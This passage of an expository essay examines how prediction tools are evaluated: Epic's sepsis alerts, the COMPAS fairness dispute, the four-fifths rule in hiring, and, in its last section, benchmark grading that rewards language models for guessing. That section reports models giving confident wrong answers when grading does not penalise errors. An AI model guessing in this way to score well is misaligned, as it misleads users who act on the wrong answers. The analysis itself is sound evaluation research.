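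The advice about thresholds is sound, but no threshold would change the AUROC of 0.63, and a higher one would have missed more cases than the two thirds already missed. On the study's figures, only a hospital with a cost ratio between about 7 and 17 would have done better by alerting at 6 than by either ignoring the tool or evaluating every patient.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

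Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all done this local training. They used the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, which requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so the tool caught 60% of cases.

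| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that were true cases | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerts per case, whole stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Alerts per case, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

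Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. It also depends much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, AUROC fell by no more than 0.03. Epic's own figures for version 2, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, are consistent with these results.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged encounters were true cases than at Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. One hospital also can't copy another's threshold. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms at Michigan's 14. Because the score is not a probability, a hospital can't calculate its threshold solely from the ratio of its losses from missed cases and false alarms.

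The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, and excluded patients who became septic in that time. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the tool caught about 42% instead of 60%, although staff may well not need an alarm to notice patients who arrive that ill.

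### One set of patients, scored three ways

The number of alerts per case in the table depends heavily on how soon sepsis has to follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined this time limit in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis. Version 2 ran silently, so its scores could not influence treatment. The hospitals had not trained it on their own data, and the researchers used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

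They first evaluated the tool per patient, as most clinical studies do. For each patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score in the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. At the threshold of 25, the tool caught 62% of cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one.

They then evaluated it per prediction. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The average was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

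Finally, they repeated the hourly calculation but silenced the tool for eight hours after each alert, because many hospitals let staff mute alarms. The AUROC fell to 0.53.

A hypothetical patient develops sepsis at noon on her fourth day. Her score briefly passes 25 on the first day, then again at 1 a.m. and 8 a.m. on the fourth. The per-patient method looks only at the last eight hours before onset, so it records one correct alert and no false ones. If each alert is judged by whether sepsis follows within eight hours, the first two are false and the third is correct. With muting, the 1 a.m. alert silences the tool until 9 a.m., so the 8 a.m. alert never sounds and her nurse gets only the two false alarms.

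Tuttle and colleagues give a second reason why per-patient figures look so good. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the tool had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The median stay for patients with sepsis was 6.8 days. They argue that because the method covers different periods for the two groups, its AUROC does not correspond to any coherent clinical decision.

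The ratio of 24 to one is closer to what a nurse experiences when she has to judge at each alert whether the patient is about to become septic. It isn't an exact count of interruptions, because one long spell of high scores can be counted in several successive hours. If a hospital uses the first alert to put a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, six to one is the better guide. The figure of 0.53 is for the tool combined with one muting rule. Real nurses may mute only the alerts they think are false, and a hospital could mute alerts for less time.

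The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 may also be unusually large. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 at Mass General Brigham, another Boston-area health system, and found 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction with the same eight-hour horizon. Local training probably explains some of the difference. Averaging separate hourly figures may explain more, because patients still in hospital at the same hour tend to be more alike than patients in general.

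### Which patients, and which sepsis

Even a per-patient AUROC depends on which patients are included. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Many such patients, such as someone with a sprained ankle, are easy to score lower than a patient with sepsis, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. Easy comparisons probably also raised the AUROCs at Emory and MetroHealth, which were the highest in the four-system study. Half of all encounters at those two sites lasted about five hours or less.

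The results also depend on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores from 198,494 encounters against three official definitions. The last two columns use a threshold that balances sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | Flagged encounters that were true cases | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
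| SEP-1 | Federal quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs. The highest is for SEP-1, even though Epic's model was trained on Sepsis-3. Onset is later under SEP-1, at a median of 5.8 hours after arrival versus 1.7 hours for the Adult Sepsis Event, so more abnormal readings may have accumulated. Yet fewer than 7% of flagged encounters were SEP-1 cases, because the definition is so narrow. Decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little, and no more than half of the flagged encounters were true cases at any threshold.

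Differences between hospitals were just as large for version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of the sites belonged to one hospital network, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of admissions at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and in 4% to 5% at the two with the highest, so the alarm may work worst where sepsis is most common. The study of that network suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

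Epic did not overstate the performance of all its products. Patel and colleagues found a pooled AUROC of 0.79 for Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfers to intensive care and deaths, compared with 0.80 in Epic's own tests. But Epic's index of patients' risk of dying scored 0.76, compared with the 0.89 Epic reported.

Epic told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that most of the pooled studies had tested first-generation models, that its current sepsis model has local training built in, and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. These points are fair, but Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, while 95 had version 2. The older results still applied to patients at the organisations using version 1.

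### Whether the alarms help patients

Accuracy figures do not measure whether patients get better care. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a tool used at two emergency departments, where an alert to a nurse prompted a short staff meeting about the child. The tool was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after its introduction, children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of children (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that chance could explain.

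The study compared care before and after, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to these improvements. It still shows why a lower accuracy figure is not enough to decide whether to buy a tool, since a regular meeting about sick children may help even when the alert that prompts it is often wrong.

Evidence for Epic's own alarm is mixed. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomized trial in its emergency department before version 2 existed. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists could see the warnings got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. Epic has also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked version 1 to fewer sepsis deaths. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and staff may have begun recognizing milder cases, which would lower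 the death rate among sepsis patients even if treatment did not improve.

The benefit to patients, including the 183 who were overlooked, also depends on staff continuing to respond to the alerts. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that version 1 sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

### Faults in the objective, the threshold and the population

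Version 1's label was a specification failure under the three-part test. Epic knew that hospitals wanted warnings before their doctors acted, since it described the tool's purpose as finding patients who might otherwise go unnoticed. Even a model that perfectly predicted billed sepsis, timed to when doctors responded to the sepsis, would warn them too late. Hospitals could not correct this by changing the threshold, because that cannot make a score rise before the doctor's order that raises it. A better label, based on the Sepsis-3 definition, had been available since 2016. Version 2's large improvement supports this conclusion, though some of the improvement comes from local training and a more flexible type of model.

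Version 2 still has a milder form of the same problem. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never receives a culture and antibiotics does not count as septic, so a case that everyone missed is labeled as not septic in the training data. The label therefore leaves out some of the patients Epic says it wants to find. This is harder to call a specification failure, because hospital records do not identify patients with untreated sepsis. Doctors could find such cases by reviewing records by hand, but probably not for the hundreds of thousands of encounters used in training.

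As Epic argued in 2021, it is up to the hospital to choose between catching more cases and raising fewer alarms. The hospital also sets the rule for muting alerts. A hospital that left version 2's alert threshold at 25 without checking its own data, or muted alerts for eight hours at a time, could lose much of the model's value, and the model would not be at fault. The low share of true alerts is mostly due to limits on what the model can do. Sepsis is rare, and Wong and colleagues note that every sepsis prediction model produces many false alarms.

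Version 1's results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within one network, apparently because the patients differed. Epic had sold one fixed formula to hundreds of hospitals after testing it at three health systems, and it knew that their patients would differ. Its specification is therefore partly to blame for the poor results, as it would not be if a customer had moved the tool to a new group of patients without warning. Local training was the right response.

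Tuttle and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62 from the same scores, so reporting AUROC per patient does not make the model worse. The harm comes when a hospital uses the higher figure to decide whether to buy the tool or how many nurses it needs to answer the alerts.

### How many hospitals test what they buy

Local training and thresholds leave much of the work to customers. Individual clinicians cannot do it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot see the tool's overall performance. Someone at the hospital has to collect the scores and outcomes and compare them.

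In 2023, 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test than those that bought models from outside developers. Testing was therefore less common among the hospitals that knew less about how their models worked.

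Testing has since become more common. A federal analysis, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and another 11% evaluated some. Four in five used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Only about half of the hospitals invited to take part responded, and 15% of those using predictive AI did not know whether they evaluated accuracy. Hospitals could also report that they evaluated accuracy after calculating a whole-stay AUROC, the kind of measure that made version 1 look good.

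Small hospitals also need longer to collect training data. Epic recommends training version 2 on at least 35,000 encounters. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study, both of a type with fewer than 25 beds, recorded 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost three years to collect enough data on its own.

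## Fairness metrics and who bears each kind of error

A missed case of sepsis harms a patient whom the hospital is trying to help, but in a criminal court the two kinds of error harm people whose interests conflict. The court may jail someone who would have committed no further crime because it wrongly treats them as dangerous, or expose the public to a crime it could have prevented because it wrongly treats a defendant as safe. In the best-known dispute over fairness in AI, which concerns a tool for such decisions, the two sides were counting different people's losses.

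### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe sold COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 with later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some other minor matters. It treats any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

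| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk) | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value (share of those rated higher risk who reoffended) | 63% | 59% |

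ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, citing the predictive values, which show that Black and White defendants rated higher-risk reoffended at about the same rate. The same pattern holds for individual scores. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, 60% of White and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

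Northpointe also said that ProPublica's error figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge sees the score before anyone knows whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge needs to know how likely someone with that score is to reoffend. The false positive rate describes people who turned out not to reoffend, and nobody can identify them at the hearing.

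ProPublica replied that judges were the product's main customers and that things looked very different to defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that a system like this might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. Northpointe defended a measure that suits the customer, while ProPublica measured what happened to defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year dataset contained too large a share of reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this flaw does little to settle the argument. The two error rates barely change, but the predictive value for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52% if the error rates stay exactly the same. Nearly half of the people COMPAS rated higher risk would then not have reoffended.

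### What the errors cost

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculates how unequal error rates would affect defendants if a court gave everyone rated higher risk 12 months in jail and jailed nobody else. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve 5.4 months on average and White defendants 2.8. The gap is the 12-month sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

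The public bears most of the harm from false negatives, as victims of crimes that detention would have prevented. Defendants gain from these errors, and in Broward County White reoffenders gained more often. The court pays for the jail places that false positives fill, and it takes the blame when someone it released commits a crime.

The burden changes when agencies use the score to give high-scoring people extra help to stay out of trouble, as some do. A false positive then gives help to someone who did not need it, and a false negative withholds it from someone who did. The same false positive rates of 45% and 23% would favor Black defendants, so error rates do not show who is harmed unless we also know how the score is used.

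The argument over ProPublica's cutoff was partly about how much harm each kind of error does. Critics thought that only scores of 8 or more should count as high risk. ProPublica tried this and found that Black defendants were then three times as likely as White defendants to get a false high-risk rating. Chouldechova adds that a cutoff this high conflicts with published estimates of the cost ratio, which run from 2.6 to over 15.

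Those estimates are hard to apply to detention. Under the threshold rule, a ratio of 2.6 justifies flagging anyone whose risk exceeds 28%, and a ratio of 15 lowers that threshold to 6%. About 31% of the defendants COMPAS rated low risk reoffended, or roughly 24% in the corrected data. At 24%, a court with a ratio above about 3.2 should flag even the average low-risk defendant. Few judges would accept jailing nearly everyone to prevent arrests that include misdemeanours. A single ratio probably cannot cover crimes as different as shoplifting and murder, or responses as different as jail and closer supervision.

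### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova shows that the two sides were asking for things that no tool could deliver together. Suppose a share *p* of a group reoffends. This share is the group's base rate. If the tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, it correctly flags

*p* × (1 − FNR)

of the whole group. If PPV is the predictive value, there are 1 − PPV wrong flags for every PPV correct ones. Wrong flags therefore make up

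*p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

of the group. The false positive rate, FPR, counts wrong flags only among the share 1 − *p* who do not reoffend. Dividing by that share gives the identity

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool has the same predictive value and the same miss rate for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. Suppose the tool has a predictive value of 60% and a miss rate of 35% for both groups, whose base rates are 50% and 40%.

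| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of reoffenders) | 390 | 312 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of everyone flagged) | 260 | 208 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The tool's designer can equalize the false positive rates, but only by changing the miss rate or the predictive value. If the predictive value stays at 60%, lowering the false positive rate to 29% in the group with the higher base rate means missing 57% of that group's reoffenders. Alternatively, the designer could let both groups have a false positive rate of 43% and a miss rate of 35%. A flag would then be right 60% of the time in the group with the higher base rate and 50% of the time in the other.

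Chouldechova finds that if Black defendants in the Broward data had the same false positive rate as White defendants, and the predictive value stayed at 59%, the miss rate for Black defendants would rise to about 70%. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to let predictive values differ, since even a small difference allows much more balanced error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores, with no threshold involved. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

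A short calculation shows why. Let *a* be the average score of people who reoffend and *b* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate. For groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, this means

0.5*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.5 and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* = 0.4.

The only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations become one and other solutions exist, such as giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any method of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates. It does not show which condition to give up.

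### Is a fairness metric a cost assignment?

One response is that choosing a fairness metric, such as equal false positive rates, is a way of deciding how much each group's errors matter.

1. A court that has good risk estimates and uses them efficiently detains the defendants above some threshold.
2. Each threshold is the best choice for exactly one cost ratio. A threshold *t* corresponds to a ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*.
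3. If risk is spread differently in two groups, equal false positive rates usually require a different threshold for each.
4. A court that equalizes false positive rates therefore makes the same decisions as a court that ignores fairness metrics and uses a different cost ratio for each group.

The conclusion is that requiring the metric amounts to assigning those costs.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues derive the premises about thresholds mathematically. They value a policy by the number of violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed amount, measured in crimes, for each person detained. The best policy then applies a single risk threshold to everyone, equal to that amount. If the policy must also produce equal false positive rates across groups, or detain an equal share of each group, the best policy sets a separate threshold for each group.

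A court might, for example, detain Black defendants whose risk of committing a violent crime is above 20% and White defendants whose risk is above 10%. It would then be acting as if a missed violent crime were as bad as four wrongful detentions when the defendant is Black and nine when the defendant is White. The thresholds do not show why these ratios differ. The court might consider it more than twice as bad to detain a Black defendant wrongly, perhaps because of past injustice. Or it might consider a violent crime less than half as serious when a Black defendant commits it, which would be hard to defend to the victims.

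A single threshold also assigns weights to the two kinds of error, because it applies the same ratio to everybody. In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) argues that anyone who cares about both fairness and accuracy should value a tool by a weighted sum of utilities, one for each measure. The argument relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which requires the person's preferences to follow the standard axioms of expected utility and to favour a tool that does better on every measure. The weights determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a gain in fairness, and Kinney leaves their size to moral argument.

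*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) treats the weight given to each type of error and parity between groups as separate choices. Its method minimizes a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives while allowing groups' false negative rates to differ by a small tolerance. A court using it would have to state both the relative weight it gives each error and how large a difference between groups it will accept, which makes each choice easier to challenge.

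### Fairness without costs

Some philosophers deny that fairness in prediction has anything to do with the losses that errors cause. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that a perfectly fair tool can violate almost every statistical criterion of fairness. In one of his examples, people in two rooms flip coins. In the first room, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In the second, 10 people have coins with a 60% chance and 10 have coins with a 40% chance. A tool reads the chance printed on each coin and predicts heads whenever that chance exceeds 50%.

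On average, ten people in each room get heads. The tool wrongly predicts heads for 30% of those who get tails in the first room and 40% in the second. It misses 10% of heads in the first room and 40% in the second, and its predictions of heads are correct 75% and 60% of the time, respectively. Yet it applies the same rule to everyone and uses all the available information. Hedden concluded that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness. Because the base rates are equal, the example also shows that equal base rates alone do not remove the conflict for a useful tool.

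In Hedden's coin-flip example, however, a wrong prediction harms no one. If the tool's predictions sent people to jail, those in the second room would have grounds to complain, though perhaps about the jailing rather than the predictions. The example is good evidence that unequal error rates do not prove a tool unfair, but it does not give a court a reason to ignore who bears the errors.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reach a similar view from statistics and economics. They favour estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating people with similar risks alike. This can mean using group membership. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men for this reason. Northpointe offered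 a version for women, but Broward County did not use it. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk there reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men.

Calibration is a weak safeguard by itself, though. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every White defendant. One in five people in each group reoffends, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores White defendants' records and gives them all 20%. Every score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains no White defendants. Northpointe's evidence that scores mean the same thing for both groups would not reveal such a scheme.

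Another objection appeals to rights. The law professor Danielle Citron told ProPublica that the whole point of due process is to keep people from being falsely accused. Someone who thinks defendants have a right against wrongful detention may deny that preventing enough crimes would justify violating it, and would then reject Kinney's weighted sum outright.

The argument about hidden costs also has a gap, because people who support equal error rates are not stating a cost ratio. If a county's White defendants became riskier on average, keeping false positive rates equal would require new thresholds, and the implied cost ratios would change even if nobody's opinion of wrongful detention had. A court can still work out what ratios its chosen metric implies and ask whether it is willing to defend them.

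### Replacing parity with people's utilities

Some researchers would drop parity metrics and count everyone's gains and losses directly. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) uses three utilities: one for the decision-maker, one for the people it decides about, and one for a social planner who looks at how the second utility is distributed between groups. Equal error rates can hide unequal harm, because a qualified applicant with few alternatives loses more from a refused loan than one who can borrow elsewhere.

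Gupta and colleagues tested lending rules on German credit data of the kind whose loss table Elkan criticised. One set of rules offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal approval rates for people who would repay. Many of those rules did worse on the bank's expected profit and the applicants' welfare than rules chosen for profit and welfare.

How much profit the bank gave up for fairness depended heavily on the planner's theory of justice. A planner who wanted to help the worst-off group as much as possible could use different rules for each group and leave the bank with about 98% of its maximum profit. Eliminating inequality between groups left it with less than 75%. Making the better-off group worse off can also produce equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly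 worse off.

This approach makes the losses of affected people explicit, but someone has to assign numbers to them. Defendants and judges would give very different numbers, and asking them creates other problems.

### The disputed price of fairness in court

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much fairness rules would harm the public in Broward County. They trained their own risk model on 3,377 defendants and counted only new arrests for violent crime. The table compares three fairness rules with the policy that best prevented violent crime. Each policy detained 30% of defendants.

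| Rule | Detainees whom the safest policy would release | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Detain equal shares of each group | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detain equal shares among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The safest policy detained 32% of the Black defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14% of the White defendants who would not.

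*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that such estimates start from the wrong baseline. Courts want to know who will commit crimes, but the data only show whom the police arrest. If police arrest Black offenders more readily, a fairness constraint may correct the predictions instead of distorting them. In its analysis, models like COMPAS made the racial bias in the data worse, and fairness constraints did not reduce accuracy in predicting who will commit crimes.

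Suppose 60% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch five-sixths of the reoffenders in one group and two-thirds in the other. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, as in the earlier example. A tool calibrated to arrests would overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's, and the conflict between fairness metrics would come from the difference in policing. The health-risk score trained on spending has a similar problem.

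It is uncertain how much this applies to violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that researchers believe arrests for violent offences are less prone to such bias than arrests for minor ones, which is a reason to take the estimates of 4% to 9% seriously. But Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear only 46% of violent crimes, so most of the outcomes that matter are missing from the data. If police are more likely to solve violent crimes by Black offenders, the estimates are probably too high, but this cannot be checked with the Broward records.

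These doubts also affect whether COMPAS counts as a specification failure under the three-part test. The gap in error rates alone does not make it one, because no rival score could have met both sides' standards. A court that wanted equal error rates could also set a separate threshold for each race, although American law treats government decisions based on race as suspect. The label is a stronger ground for complaint, because Northpointe could have known that arrests differ from crimes, and changing the thresholds cannot fix a ranking based on the wrong outcome. But arrests and convictions are usually all that anyone records, so it is unclear whether a much better label was available.

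### When people respond to the stakes

The impossibility results treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who choose their behavior based on how an institution will classify them and the consequences of that classification. Base rates then depend on the institution's policy, and the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values can disappear.

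Their method has two stages. In a hypothetical example, an agency flags firms for breaking safety rules. Half of the small firms break them, compared with 40% of large firms, because complying costs small firms more. The agency first randomizes some of its flags so that both groups face the same error rates. It then raises the fine for small firms until only 40% of them break the rules. Because the base rates are now equal too, flagged firms in both groups are equally likely to have broken the rules. But a small firm now pays a larger fine than a large firm for the same flag.

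Governments already vary consequences in this way, for example when they scale fines to income. But applying the method to COMPAS could require longer jail terms for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same rating. Few people who object to unequal error rates would prefer that. The model also suits decisions about whether to comply with a rule better than it suits arrest records, which depend on the police as well as on defendants. Penn and Patty find a broad set of circumstances in which equal consequences are compatible with the other criteria, but they show that the two are not always compatible.

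### Hiring tools and the four-fifths rule

In hiring, the law has given vendors a fairness metric they can use as a guarantee. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, US federal agencies compare the share of applicants selected from each group. They generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. In 2020, Manish Raghavan and colleagues examined the public claims of 18 vendors of hiring assessments. Vendors that described how they dealt with bias often referred to the four-fifths rule.

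The ratio is easy to calculate and needs no data on how well anyone performs at work, so it can't show whether a tool selects qualified people. In the invented example below, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 200 of each are qualified. Two tools each select 100 men, of whom 80 are qualified, and 80 women. One tool assesses women as carefully as men and the other picks women at random, but both have the same ratio.

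| | Careful tool | Careless tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women's selection rate divided by men's | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qualified women selected | 64 | 32 |
| Qualified women rejected | 136 | 168 |
| Interviews with unqualified people | 36 | 68 |

Both tools pass, but with the careless one, the employer interviews nearly twice as many unqualified people, and 32 more of the qualified women miss out on an interview. The women it does interview also do worse than the men, which may lead the employer to think women are weaker candidates.

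A tool that makes no errors can fail the same rule. If 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants were qualified, selecting exactly the qualified people would give a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. More generally, Wu and colleagues point out that a classifier with no errors violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. They also describe software that alters training data to remove disparate impact, usually with 0.8 as the limit. A vendor that uses such software makes the metric it guarantees part of the training process.

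The ratio measures one of the employer's losses, since a large gap in selection rates can lead to a lawsuit, but it covers only part of the legal question. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court found a company's diploma requirement discriminatory because it excluded many Black workers and had little relation to job performance. The same requirement would have been legal if the job had needed it. An employer whose tool falls below four-fifths therefore needs evidence that the tool predicts performance, which a certificate about selection rates doesn't provide.

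New York City's bias-audit law, enforced since July 2023, has the same limitation. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year, and must publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the audit to report how many qualified people the tool rejects. An applicant can learn from the summary whether a tool selects groups at similar rates, but not how well it recognizes qualified people.

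Auditors would struggle to report how many good applicants a hiring tool misses, even if the law required it, because employers never find out how the people they rejected would have performed. To estimate that number, an employer would have to hire some applicants whom the tool scored poorly and bear the losses from those who performed badly.

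## Chatbots and agents scored on benchmarks

Chatbot vendors can count errors more easily than employers can, because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) comes with an answer key. But most benchmarks count only right answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A user who acts on a wrong answer may end up much worse off than one who gets no answer.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

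*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models still hallucinate partly because benchmarks grade them like students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A student who doesn't know an answer should always guess, because a guess might earn a point and a blank earns nothing. Vendors use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, which favours models that guess.

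Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Under plain accuracy, a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and abstaining is worth nothing. Now take a user to whom a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, and who neither gains nor loses from "I don't know". For this user the guess is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.5.

If the chance of being right is *p*, answering helps this user only when *p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > 4/5. The user's threshold is therefore 80%. With a penalty of *L* in place of 4, the threshold is *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), and solving for the penalty gives

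*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the 3 as a 2.) This is the same rule as the one for flagging patients, with a wrong answer as the false alarm and a withheld right answer as the miss. Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their paper, points out that no model will answer everything correctly, because some questions are unanswerable. A model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

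*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The results show how much the grading matters. The last row applies the penalty of 4.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Wrong | 76.8 | 20.8 |
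| No answer | 2.6 | 63.2 |
| Points for the user with an 80% threshold | −286.6 | −67.2 |

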